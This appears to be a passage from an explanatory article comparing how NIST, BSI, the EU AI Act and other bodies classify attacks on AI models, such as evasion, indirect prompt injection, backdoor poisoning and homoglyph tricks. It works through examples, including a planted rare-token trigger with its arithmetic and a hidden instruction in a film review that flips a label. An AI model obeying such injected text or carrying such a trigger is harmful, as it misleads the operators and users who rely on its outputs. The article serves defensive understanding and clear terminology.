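| R28 | Poisoned evaluation model | Indirect prompt injections |

BSI now lists small changes to the text as R27. A reference to "BSI's risk R26" should include the version number, because R26 could mean an attack on the training data or an attack on the input. Version 2.0 includes a section that matches the old numbers to the new ones.

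The November 2025 guide has probably shifted the everyday meaning of "evasion attack" further. Paganini describes evasion attacks as happening while a model is running, not during training, which fits every kind of altered input. The Decoder presents them as hidden instructions, and Hussain writes that the literature often calls them prompt injections, jailbreaks or adversarial attacks. Someone who learns the term from these summaries may never connect it with a misspelled word. Hussain's list also makes the terms look like synonyms, which they aren't in NIST's report.

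### Six hard cases

These differences matter most in borderline cases. The table classifies six of them under the definitions in NIST's March 2025 edition and BSI's guide to generative AI.

| Case | NIST | BSI |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental typo | No attack | No attack, but a risk of normal use |
| A homoglyph in hate speech sent to a classifier | Evasion | Evasion |
| A hidden instruction on a web page | Indirect prompt injection | Evasion (indirect prompt injection) |
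| A rare-token trigger planted in training data | Backdoor poisoning | Poisoning (backdoor attack) |
| A membership-inference query | Privacy compromise | Privacy attack |
| The teacher's homoglyphs in a homework problem | No clear entry | Evasion |

All of these except the typo are adversarial attacks in the broad sense. BSI and NIST agree on four of the six.

The homoglyph case is simple only because the system is a classifier. Suppose a website uses one language model to label posts and write short replies to them. If a homoglyph makes the model choose the wrong label, that is evasion under NIST's scheme. If it makes the model write an irrelevant reply, NIST's index has no evasion entry for that result. BSI would count both as evasion, because its general definition covers any deliberate manipulation of the model's response.

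A hidden instruction can also make an attack fit two of NIST's categories. For example, a review might call a film dull but contain an instruction to label the review positive. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has changed the label by altering the input, as in an evasion attack. The attacker has also put an instruction into text that someone else's system processes, which is an indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues don't say which category takes precedence when a generative model is used as a classifier. "Indirect prompt injection" is the more informative name because it shows the operator that the model mistook text for an instruction, which a spelling corrector wouldn't prevent.

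A planted trigger looks like an evasion attack to anyone who sees only the final input. Suppose the string "fortawesome" appears in none of the counting classifier's training reviews, so its weight is zero. An attacker adds 30 fake reviews to the training data, each containing only this string and labelled positive. The weight becomes ln((0 + 1) / (30 + 1)) = −3.4. The attacker later adds "fortawesome" to the review of the dull film with the terrible ending. The lead of "negative" falls from 2.5 to −0.9, and the probability of "negative" falls from 92% to 28%.

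The added string would have had no effect without the false training reviews, so both authorities call the attack poisoning, even though it also needs an altered input. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. If the attacker had found a rare string that already happened to have a misleading weight, the same final review would be an evasion attack. An operator can tell the two apart only by examining the training data.

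A membership-inference attacker also queries the trained model through its normal input, but this isn't evasion, because the attacker doesn't need a wrong answer and may send the text unchanged.

### The teacher's homoglyphs

The hardest case to classify comes from Alexander and colleagues, who describe a teacher disguising a digit in a homework problem to mislead a chatbot.

This is an evasion attack by BSI's definition, because the teacher alters the input to manipulate the response. The definition has no exception for good motives. Alt and colleagues' definition of an attacker includes anyone who deliberately tries to disrupt the function of an IT system.

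Under NIST's scheme, the altered problem is an adversarial example because it is a modified input that causes misbehaviour. The type of attack is less clear. NIST lists evasion only for predictive AI, and a chatbot that writes out a solution is generative. A direct prompting attack has to come from the main user, who here is the student. That leaves indirect prompt injection, in which a third party manipulates material that the model takes in. But Vassilev and colleagues say such attacks are possible because generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A disguised digit is not an instruction, so "injection" would be a misleading name for it.

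Alexander and colleagues avoid the problem by using "adversarial perturbation" instead of "attack" in their title. The term describes what they did to the text without implying wrongdoing.

### The wording of other bodies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both "evasion" and "adversarial" terms. Article 15 requires protection for high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". It lists data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks separately. Recital 76, which explains the aims of these rules, uses "adversarial attacks" in the narrow sense, listing them alongside membership inference as examples of attacks on trained models.

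Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording could cover it, since a model that obeys a hidden instruction arguably makes a mistake. BSI and NIST disagree on whether "evasion" includes prompt injection, so their publications don't settle the question. Article 15 doesn't distinguish between predictive and generative models, so it covers the altered film review more clearly than NIST's index covers the altered arithmetic problem.

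MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE runs, has separate entries for evading a model and for prompt injection, so it is closer to NIST than to BSI on this point. Vassilev and colleagues cite the catalogue for examples of evasion attacks on security products, such as Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection. They add that researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations and that they didn't lead to attacks in the wild.

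Two older texts from standards bodies use different names for these attacks. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, treats "adversarial attacks" as one threat alongside data poisoning and model stealing. The European standards organisation ETSI calls the corresponding category "evasion" in GR SAI 005, its 2021 report on countermeasures. Both texts date from before prompt injection became a common concern, so they are no guide to whether it belongs under evasion.

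### A rule for reading and writing the terms

Readers can tell which sense of "adversarial attack" a text uses by how it classifies poisoning. The term has its broad sense if it includes poisoning. If poisoning is a separate category, the term has its narrow sense and probably means roughly the same as "evasion attack". Some texts, including NIST's, use both senses, so readers may have to check each passage.

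BSI counts prompt injection as an evasion attack, while NIST's 2025 edition puts it in a separate category. A figure such as "80% of companies have defences against evasion attacks" (an invented example) therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the survey used.

It is safest to use "adversarial attack" for the broad sense and "evasion attack" for altered inputs to a finished model, and to state whether prompt injection is included. "Adversarial example" is the right term for the altered text itself, provided that it makes the model go wrong. A writer who relies on an official definition should name the authority and the edition.

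Naming the edit, the system and the effect also makes a claim clearer. "The classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attacks" could refer to false training data, stolen parameters or a misspelled word. "Replacing two letters with look-alike digits made the classifier label a negative film review positive" has only one meaning, and it stays correct if NIST or BSI changes its terms again.
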